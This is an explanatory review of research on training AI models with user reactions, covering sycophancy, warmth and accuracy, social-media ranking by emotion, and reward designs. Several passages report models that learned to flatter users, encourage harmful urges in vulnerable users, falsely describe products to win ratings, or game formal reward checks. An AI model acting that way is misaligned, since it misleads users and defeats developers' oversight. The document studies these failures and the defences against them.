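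A reaction vector could reduce the risk if it recorded the user's unease as well as their relief, and if the developers gave unease enough weight to cancel the reward. But no reaction during the conversation, however detailed, could reveal the failed booking, because the user believes it succeeded.

Williams and colleagues did not test with real users, partly because it would have been costly and raised ethical problems. They argue that their results matter if even a small fraction of real people reward harmful answers.

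### How people rate conversations that may harm them

Ratings of Claude somewhat support that assumption. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, moral judgments that were not their own, or actions they might regret. They call this risk disempowerment potential because a single conversation seldom shows whether harm followed.

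Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. For conversations that people had also labelled, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one severity level of the human ratings. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

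The assistant most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing too readily. In some severe cases, it told people who believed they were being watched that ordinary events confirmed their belief. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people sent word for word. Users usually asked for this validation or advice, so the behaviour was often closer to sycophancy than manipulation.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms than to the average conversation.

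Ratings were more mixed when there were signs of actual harm. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice or moral judgment, often expressing regret, but still above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Waiting for later reactions would therefore help with mistakes that users come to recognise, but not with false beliefs they continue to hold.

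These ratings do not show that people preferred the harmful answers, because nobody knows how they would have rated better ones. They also cover whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give feedback. The study found that harmful potential became more common in rated conversations over the year, but it could not determine why and did not test whether training on thumbs ratings had caused any of the increase.

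Sharma and colleagues tested what a reward model would encourage. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed how often it chose a harmful one, although a selector built to avoid harm did find less harmful answers. The ordinary reward model therefore did not share the apparent bias of the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it did not correct the problem either.

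### Does a warmer assistant make more mistakes?

Training on reactions can also make an assistant warmer, as training on heart reactions did at Meta. Warmth may reduce accuracy even if the assistant never learns to manipulate anyone.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers. The rate of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30.

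The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap was therefore widest when users seemed most in need of support, even though training didn't reward the warm models for targeting them.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset, can make a model worse whatever the style of the examples. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused most of the damage.

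Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a larger set of conversations from the same source, and added a control that used the original answers with their tone unchanged. The control often lowered scores at least as much as the warm version. A Llama model's accuracy on common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% with both. A DeepSeek model's mathematics score fell from 82% to 55% with the original answers and to 59% with the warm ones.

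Shi and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the mismatch between casual chats and factual tests. When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, warm answers reduced accuracy much less. The Llama model's accuracy stayed at 74% on questions about common falsehoods.

Both teams may be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and fine-tuning of any kind may degrade small models more. Shi and colleagues also tested medicine and common falsehoods with multiple-choice questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues scored written answers, which leave more room to soften a correction.

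The new training examples did not prevent the loss of honesty, however. Shi and colleagues tested whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27% after training on warm examples, and only to 42% after training on examples whose tone suited the task, such as firm answers to mistaken users and warm ones to people seeking support. The other two models also scored lower with uniform warmth than with a varied tone.

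The effect of personality on sycophancy also depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable characters played by 13 models. Agreeable characters were considerably more sycophantic in some models, but in others the link was absent or reversed.

All of these experiments changed the assistant's tone through examples or instructions. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues instead rewarded empathy directly, which is closer to training on emotional reactions. They ran it once, on one 7-billion-parameter model. The model became more empathetic but recalled fewer facts, became slightly more sycophantic and contradicted its own beliefs more often.

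## What happened when social media feeds were ranked by emotional response?

Much of the evidence that training on reactions can teach manipulation comes from simulated users. Social media companies have done something similar with billions of real users, choosing which posts to show people based on how they responded to earlier ones. Facebook's emoji reactions are the closest precedent for emotional feedback to an assistant, because users named their own feelings and the company turned those reactions into a score.

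### How Facebook weighted feelings

In February 2016, Facebook added five reactions alongside its Like button: Love, Haha, Wow, Sad and Angry. *Reactions Now Available Globally* (Krug, 2016) reports that the company chose them through more than a year of focus groups and surveys, and also studied the feelings people already expressed in comments and stickers. DW reported that Facebook would at first treat any reaction much like a Like, as a sign that the user wanted more posts of that type, and hoped to learn over time how to weight each one.

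A year later Facebook announced that reactions would count more than likes. Shah explained in *Facebook is changing the way it ranks posts* that choosing an emoji takes longer than tapping Like, so the company assumed that users who chose one cared more. Facebook gave every emoji the same weight, whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant.

Facebook publicly described this weight as "a little more than likes", but it was five likes according to internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses the documents to trace how the weight changed.

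| Date | What Facebook did | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Launched the emoji | about 1 |
| 2017 | Raised all emoji equally | 5 |
| 2018 | Cut all emoji equally | 4 |
| April 2019 | Introduced a way to demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions | 4 |
| 2020 | Cut all emoji equally | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | Stopped counting anger and raised love to 2 | 0 |

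These weights matter because of how feeds rank posts. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a weighted sum. For each post, software predicts how likely the user is to take each kind of action, and calculates

score = weight(like) × P(like) + weight(reaction) × P(reaction) + weight(comment) × P(comment) + …

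Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of giving it a heart. The same user has a 3% chance of liking a post that accuses a politician of corruption and a 2% chance of clicking the angry face. If every click counts as one like, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.105 to the accusation's 0.05. If each emoji reaction counts as five likes, the accusation ranks higher, with 0.13 to 0.125. Under the September 2020 weights, the photo ranks higher again, with 0.11 to 0.03.

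A Facebook employee warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts, including those that make users angry, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague agreed that this was possible. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content.

Users had little idea how their clicks affected the ranking. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once publicly suggested that people could use the angry face to show that they disliked something, but doing so led the algorithm to show them more posts of that kind.

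### How people who post adapted

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes an internal point system in which a like earned 1 point, a reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve people's well-being by getting them to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other engagement.

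Publishers and political parties soon learned that the new system favored divisive and negative posts. The chief executive of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that a divisive post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, while articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

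These are the parties' own explanations, and in Spain the conflict over Catalan independence was making politics more hostile anyway. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, which makes a purely local cause less likely.

Facebook's own experiments could easily have missed this effect. The company compared people who got the new ranking with a holdout group who kept the old one. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal results showing that the new ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. But both groups read posts by the same publishers and parties. If those posts became angrier, both groups saw the change, so the comparison would show no difference.

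Surveys of ordinary users could detect a change that affected everyone. When Facebook's data scientists ran them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. The surveys could not establish the cause, so neither method was enough on its own.

### Why the fix took three years

Facebook could have given each emotion its own weight much sooner. A July 2019 proposal would have reduced the weight of several emoji reactions to that of a like or to zero. A later version kept love and sadness reactions worth four likes each because they seemed safer. The company rejected the plan at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that the company had chosen caution "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types".

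The reluctance had a reasonable basis. Staff pointed out that anger is a "core human emotion" and that posts that provoke it may be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Few people would want a company to decide that citizens should be less angry about corruption. But weighting the reactions equally also meant judging that anger was as good a reason as love to show someone similar posts.

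Facebook's post scores also had no upper limit, which weakened its attempts to reduce the damage. When its software judged a post harmful, the company could halve the post's score. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. Developers of assistants could make the same mistake if they combined a modest penalty for harm with an unlimited reward for pleasing people.

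After Facebook set the weight of anger to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users were apparently as active as before, even though Facebook had given anger extra weight to keep people engaged.

This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Facebook changed other weights at the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Merrill and Oremus also do not report how large the improvements were.

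### How much did anger count?

Some commentators thought the Post had exaggerated the role of anger. Reason (2021) pointed out that love carried the same weight as anger and that people clicked it about 25 times as often. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* proposed a new headline saying that Facebook had given all the new emoji too much weight, with unintended consequences.

Click counts partly support this criticism. According to a 2020 document, users clicked Like 63 billion times a week, Love 11 billion times and Angry 429 million times. At the original weight of five, the Love reactions would have been worth 55 billion likes and the Angry reactions about 2.1 billion. Angry reactions would have made up less than 2% of the points from these three buttons.

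A reaction that is rare overall can still determine where a particular post appears. In the invented example, the angry face accounted for 0.10 of the accusation's 0.13 points. Political figures could also write posts to provoke angry reactions, and Facebook's research in 2019 found that they were "weaponizing" the reaction.

Facebook's separate reaction buttons let its data scientists discover that posts which made people angry were more likely to contain misinformation. They could not have discovered this with only a Like button. But the ranking formula still treated every reaction as approval.

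Negative feedback was more useful when Facebook counted it against a post. Cunningham and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which the company used signals such as clicks on the X that hides a post to predict which posts a user would dislike. Using these predictions in ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were "worth your time" by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Such signals are scarce, though, and Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

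### What Twitter's algorithm made people feel

Facebook's records contain clicks, which are an unreliable guide to what people feel. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked people directly how they felt in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of 806 Twitter users in the United States recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers separately gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

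Participants then judged all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how strongly the tweet made them feel each of those emotions. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. It did not use anyone's declared feelings, but it still selected more emotional tweets. The table compares the algorithm's choices with the newest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

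| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets. Readers would prefer it to about 52% of them, which is hardly better than chance. For political tweets, readers would prefer the algorithm's choice to about 43%.

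Readers also felt sadder (+0.09), more anxious (+0.12) and happier (+0.12). Ranking by engagement selected tweets that aroused more of every emotion Milli and colleagues measured. They had expected happiness to rise and the unpleasant emotions to fall, because a platform's owners want people to come back.

Whether Twitter's algorithm counts as an improvement on showing the newest tweets first depends on how a developer weights each emotion, as with the café owner's reaction vector. A developer who rewarded only happiness would have judged the algorithm better, but subtracting anger with equal weight would have reversed that judgment, because anger rose by more than happiness.

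The tweets the algorithm selected also made readers feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). Because the researchers compared tweets during a single visit, they could not tell how long these feelings lasted. Their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Ranking by what people say they want

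Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to build a third timeline for each person from their stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see them. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the ones Twitter chose, and readers' feelings changed in the same directions. The timeline was also less partisan and contained less hostility towards political groups.

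The timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other. The more pleasant feed people had asked for also challenged them less. This resembles sycophancy, although it came from considered survey answers rather than careless clicks.

The researchers reduced the problem by adding a rule about content. When two tweets had the same score, they gave the higher rank to the one without hostility towards the other side, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced the number of hostile tweets without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

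Each timeline drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from political opponents if there had been more to choose from. An earlier Facebook study that Milli and colleagues cite found the opposite pattern when it defined people's groups by race or religion, with ranking by stated preference showing people less from their own group.

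Users can also state what they want in general, without judging individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that scores posts on a standard list of human values and lets users set the weight of each. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. Facebook's staff had been reluctant to weight emotions differently, and this design leaves the equivalent choice to each user.

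In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults ranked news for imaginary users. Their comments suggested that platforms keep using engagement because it suits their business, not because it reflects what users value. The study found stated preferences promising as a supplement to engagement signals, not a replacement.

### What platforms learned from asking users

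The Twitter participants rated every tweet, which few people would do in everyday use. Platforms instead show a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" under a small random sample of posts. They train a model to predict how each user would answer about the other posts, much as a reward model predicts preferences. Cunningham and colleagues discussed these surveys at a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which were already using them.

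The main advantage of surveys is random sampling. A small share of users and posts usually accounts for most clicks, and some people click strategically to push posts up or down. With a survey, the platform can choose which users to ask and which posts to ask about, although people can still decline to answer.

However, the answers are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only 4% of the variation in answers. Weak predictions can still be useful when they affect many posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question in ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

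The wording of the question also affects users' answers. Platforms often got different results when they asked users whether a post angered them personally and whether it would anger others. The same was true of asking whether users liked a post and whether it was "good for the world". Users also rarely gave ratings below 4 out of 5. YouTube responded by offering the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which gave satisfied users four levels to choose from. Asking users whether an AI assistant's answer was helpful would probably require similar care with the wording and rating options.

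Surveys and clicks can both mislead a company that looks at the results too soon. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than the comparison group. When Facebook removed several quality checks for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies typically run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a feature, which would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

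Measuring whether people are better off takes even longer. Changes to ranking usually affect broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A company needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual significance level. A popular assistant has enough users for this, but a small research team generally doesn't.

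Engagement is still a useful signal. The platforms agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people coming back than showing the newest posts first. They also found that actions that take more effort, such as leaving a reaction rather than a like, tend to be better signs that users will return. Facebook was therefore partly right in 2017 to treat an emoji as a sign that a post mattered to someone, but it also needed to know whether the post mattered in a good way.

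### Changing the order of real feeds

Recent experiments have tested the effects of changing people's feeds without the platform's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed several antidemocratic attitudes or forms of hostility towards political opponents. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their normal feeds.

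Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, the group that saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale and nearly 4 points less sadness. Both emotions rose by similar amounts in the group that saw more. Calm and excitement did not change.

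This experiment is stronger evidence than the Twitter audit that feed order affects feelings, because the researchers randomly assigned what people saw. By the survey after the experiment, the emotional effects had faded, but the change in warmth remained. A developer who measured only emotions might have concluded that the posts did no lasting harm.

Engagement did not change significantly either. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in their control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. If that is generally true, a platform can make its feed less hostile without losing much of its revenue from political posts.

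*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer experiment, found that improvements on one measure can come with losses on another. It tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants, who used a browser extension for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some versions favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Others added reliable news, posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

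On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 degrees. Daily time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds and on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. A company that relied on users' reports of their experience might have rejected the news version, even though it produced one of the clearest reductions in hostility between the parties. The version that favoured constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility about as much, without a significant decline in reported experience.

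These effects are small, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people read social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues suggest that changing a whole platform would have a larger effect because writers would adapt to the new ranking. The Polish and Spanish parties' accounts make this plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

Turning off a feed algorithm may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic feed or its newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved users' views on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the newest-first one had no comparable effect.

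This seems to be because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after users switched it off. The experiment found no significant change in well-being or in hostility between the parties. In the Twitter audit, by contrast, tweets chosen by the algorithm made readers feel worse about their political opponents. But the audit measured feelings about each tweet straight after reading, and such brief reactions may not turn into lasting attitudes.

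### What carries over to assistants

Facebook's formula rewarded anger, which hardly any developer of an assistant would do on purpose, so its results offer only a limited lesson for assistants. The Twitter audit is also indirect evidence, because that algorithm learned from replies, clicks and time spent, not from declared feelings. The audit shows that an algorithm can stir up emotions without measuring them, but it doesn't show what would happen if a company measured emotions and gave each a sensible weight.

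On social media, people who click an angry face under a report of corruption are usually condemning the corruption, and also showing their friends where they stand. Their comments can start arguments that bring in more people. A private conversation with an assistant removes an important cause of outrage because it has no audience or opponents, so anger is more likely to be a complaint about the answer. For the same reason, an assistant trained on reactions is more likely to become ingratiating than inflammatory, as Meta's did when it was trained on heart reactions. Flattery may be harder to notice than outrage, because only one person sees it and that person may enjoy it.

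Assistants also have an advantage over feeds because their users usually ask for something. Someone scrolling through a feed has not set a task, so the platform has little to measure besides engagement and survey responses. An assistant's developer can often check whether an answer is correct or a booking exists, and give that result more weight than the user's mood.

The greatest danger is that an assistant writes its own material. A feed can only choose from existing posts, so it cannot show anything more provocative than what people have written. Facebook's ranking influenced writers indirectly, over months, and some of them disliked what they were doing. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents, but "you use what works". Training changes an assistant's writing directly, and the assistant can then adapt each answer to what it knows about the user.

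This difference does make assistants easier to test. When a company gives two groups of users different versions of an assistant, each group reads what its own version writes. The company can therefore detect changes in the content by comparing the groups, which Facebook could not do with its holdout group.

Thousands of people may react to the same social media post, so a platform can check whether it appeals to people who usually disagree. In 2020, Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from across the political spectrum tended to be of much higher quality. Assistants mostly lack this check because an answer normally has only one reader. Developers could pool different users' reactions to similar answers, but an assistant that told both conservatives and liberals they were right would please both groups and appear to have broad support.

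Choosing sensible weights may also be harder than the example of anger suggests. Facebook's data scientists found that "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on toxic posts and misinformation, yet an AI developer might well treat amusement and surprise as signs of a good answer.

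## Can reactions and preferences be combined so that neither is easily gamed?

Training usually needs a single score for each answer, so a developer who records several emotions has to weight each one and add up the results. Facebook struggled to choose weights that did not reward outrage, and developers of AI assistants face the same problem with flattery.

### Why better weights are not enough

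Suppose another café owner shares the same business plan, with its sales figure ten times too high, but takes bad news more calmly than the first owner. The scores are again invented.

| | Delight | Trust | Confusion | Irritation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Flattering answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer adds delight and trust and subtracts confusion and irritation, flattery scores 1.3 and the correction 0.4. Without delight, flattery still scores higher, 0.5 to 0.2, because the correction confused and irritated the owner a little.

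Only trust favours the candid answer, by 0.1. The other three emotions favour the flattering answer by a total of 1.0, so trust must count more than ten times as much as each of them for the candid answer to win. For the first café owner, who reacted more strongly, trust would have to count more than 17 times as much. If an owner trusts the flattering answer more, as many people did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, no weight on trust would make the candid answer win.

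A weight this large also means that the assistant learns almost entirely from trust. With trust weighted at 11, the candid answer scores 6.4 and the flattering one 6.3. A wrong answer written in an authoritative tone would score 7.7 if it earned 0.7 for trust and nothing else.

Part of the difficulty is that delight varies much more than trust. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives rewards equal influence even if some vary more than others. If the developer rescaled the emotions so that the gap between the two answers was the same size for each one, trust would need to count only three times as much as the others for the answers to tie. But a gap of 0.1 in trust may be mostly noise, and rescaling would make it look as important as the large gap in delight.

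Recording more emotions may not help either. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

### A minimum standard for accuracy

A developer could instead require every answer to pass an accuracy check before emotional reactions count. Suppose a checker scores accuracy from 0 to 1, and the developer rejects any answer below 0.8. If the candid answer scores 0.95 and the flattering one 0.3, the flattering answer is rejected however much the owner enjoys it.

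Emotions can then help choose between accurate answers. If a kinder correction scores 0.4 for delight, 0.7 for trust and 0.1 each for confusion and irritation, its total of 0.9 is higher than the blunter correction's 0.4. Meta's researchers similarly proposed rewarding hearts only on answers that were also helpful.

The accuracy check, which is not an emotional signal, provides all the protection against flattery. A plain thumbs up would be just as safe with the same check. The reaction vector adds information about which accurate answer was easier to hear, and perhaps why.

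The checker therefore has the hard job, because it must notice that the flattering answer left out a correction the owner needed.

Checkable rewards also have blind spots. In an experiment reported in *LIFT* (2026), a model earned the full reward of 1 if its answer met every formal requirement in the prompt, and almost nothing otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the answer addressed the question. During training, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. One answer with a perfect score began with a string of numbers and quotation marks, because the prompt had asked for quotations nested three deep. This would have irritated a real user at once, which is a good argument for using both kinds of signal.

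### Limits instead of weights

Rejecting individual answers requires a reliable verdict on each one. Developers can also set a limit on how often an assistant goes wrong overall. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains the best-known version, Safe RLHF, which learns a reward from labels about helpfulness and a separate cost from labels about harm. Training then aims to

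maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

while keeping: average cost ≤ limit

Training usually subtracts λ × cost from the reward and keeps adjusting λ. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty, and falls when the cost is below it. *IR$^3$* (2026) compares λ to an automatic thermostat.

Suppose an answer is penalised 1 if it leaves a serious error uncorrected and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 5%. The starting model flatters the café owner half the time, β is 0.5, and the reward for flattery is 0.9 higher than for candour, as in the table. Training without the limit would raise flattery to 86%. With the limit, λ rises to about 2.4 and reduces flattery to 5%. For the first café owner, whose reactions favoured flattery by 1.6, λ would rise to about 3.1. The developer has to decide how many serious errors are acceptable, but does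 not have to guess how strongly each owner enjoys praise.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a training method that gives some goals fixed weights and others minimum scores. A developer could set minimum scores for accuracy and safety, then choose any weights for delight and trust.

Some evidence suggests that models can meet such limits with little loss of prediction accuracy. *L3Ms* (2024) trained models to reach various minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, although the reward models for the two goals tended to conflict. The trained models met the limits and predicted example answers almost as well as a model trained only to imitate those answers, with average prediction errors between 0.804 and 0.820, compared with 0.805. However, the study used the same reward models for training and for checking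 the limits, so a model that had learned to exploit their flaws would have passed.

An average can also hide harm concentrated in a small group. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, an assistant learned to encourage harmful urges in the 2% of users who were vulnerable. If the limit on harmful answers were 5%, that assistant could harm every vulnerable user and still comply. Some later methods restrict the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average, which could catch a few very harmful answers if the scoring model recognised them. Separate limits for vulnerable users would be more direct, but developers would have to know which users are vulnerable.

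*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the adjustable penalty cannot guarantee a result that is both safe and as helpful as possible. The paper instead proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the limit, so training never weakens the penalty while the assistant is still breaking the rule.

Developers can also limit how far they push a reward that is useful only up to a point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how Moskovitz and colleagues did this in 2023. They trained models to maximise the reward, plotted the results against a more trusted measure of quality, and noted where quality stopped improving. They then trained new models to reach that point and go no further. A developer could do the same with heart reactions, rewarding a moderate rise in warmth but nothing beyond it. The developer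 would again need a measure of quality other than hearts to find the right point.

### Using one trusted signal to interpret the others

Developers can estimate how much each reaction reveals about whether an answer was good, instead of choosing weights by hand. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treated whether a tweet was valuable to a user as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and used clicks, likes, replies and retweets as evidence about it.

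To connect the evidence to value, they needed an "anchor", one signal whose meaning they already knew. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people who clicked it did not value the tweet.

In the simplest version, only value affects whether a user clicks the button. Suppose users value half of all tweets, click "See less often" on 1% of them, and never click it on tweets they value. They must then click it on 2% of the tweets they don't value. The developer can use this rate to work out what other actions mean:

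share not valued = rate of "See less often" / 2%

| What the user did | Rate of "See less often" | Share not valued | Share valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the tweet | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |
| Replied to it | 0.6% | 30% | 70% |
| Opened it | 0.8% | 40% | 60% |

These rates are invented, but in the real model, which used data from millions of users, replying was also better evidence of value than clicking, and retweeting was better still. Unlike a weighted sum, the model could also learn what combinations of actions mean. For example, a reply might be a good sign alongside a like but a bad sign on its own.

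The full method lets other actions affect whether someone clicks the anchor, and it depends on three assumptions. First, the anchor must carry information about whether the user valued the tweet, whatever else the user did. Second, clicking it must not influence the other actions, which is plausible if it is the last thing a user does. Third, once someone has clicked it, their earlier actions must provide no further information about whether they valued the tweet.

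The method also requires rough estimates. Milli and colleagues compared tweets that Twitter had shown at random with tweets its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued the algorithm's choices more often. They warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value. They built their model because engagement and value can differ, so they declined to judge it by how much engagement it produced.

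For an assistant, the anchor could be a user's report that an answer had caused a mistake. The developer could then measure how often hearts, thanks and sighs precede such reports. But a café owner who doesn't discover the error won't report it. If flattered users send many hearts and few reports, the model will treat hearts as strong evidence of value. An independent check of the sales figures would be a better anchor, because it doesn't depend on what the owner notices.

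### Judging an answer after seeing what happens

Users could report more mistakes if developers asked them after they had seen the results of the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone who rates advice immediately is partly rating a prediction of how things will turn out. An assistant can get a higher rating by raising the user's hopes, even if the outcome gets worse.

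Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer the results of bad advice would be unethical. The researchers therefore simulated the outcomes:

1. A simulated customer asks a shopping assistant about three products and decides which to buy, if any.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding that a television lacks the required 8K resolution.
3. A simulated judge sees the outcome and chooses between two such experiences.
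4. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the advice that led to the better one.

The simulated outcome must not depend on what the assistant claimed. The assistant can persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but this does not change the specifications the customer sees afterwards.

When judges gave feedback immediately, training raised satisfaction while the customers' true benefit fell below zero. One model trained this way falsely described two televisions as having 8K resolution. When judges saw the outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and true benefit rose together, and the model trained on their feedback correctly stated that none of the televisions qualified.

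Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who shopped for items with specified requirements. True benefit was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and positive for a suitable one, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
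| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought. A company that asked for ratings only at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Because both assistants were trained on pairwise preferences, this is the best direct evidence that the timing of feedback can matter more than its form.

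The shopping task was unusually simple, though. Participants chose from a few set questions, received answers written in advance, and learned within minutes whether a product met a clear requirement. People who bought nothing received no further information, so their later ratings could not reflect that an assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues saw a similar problem when an assistant learned to discourage bookings it could not make.

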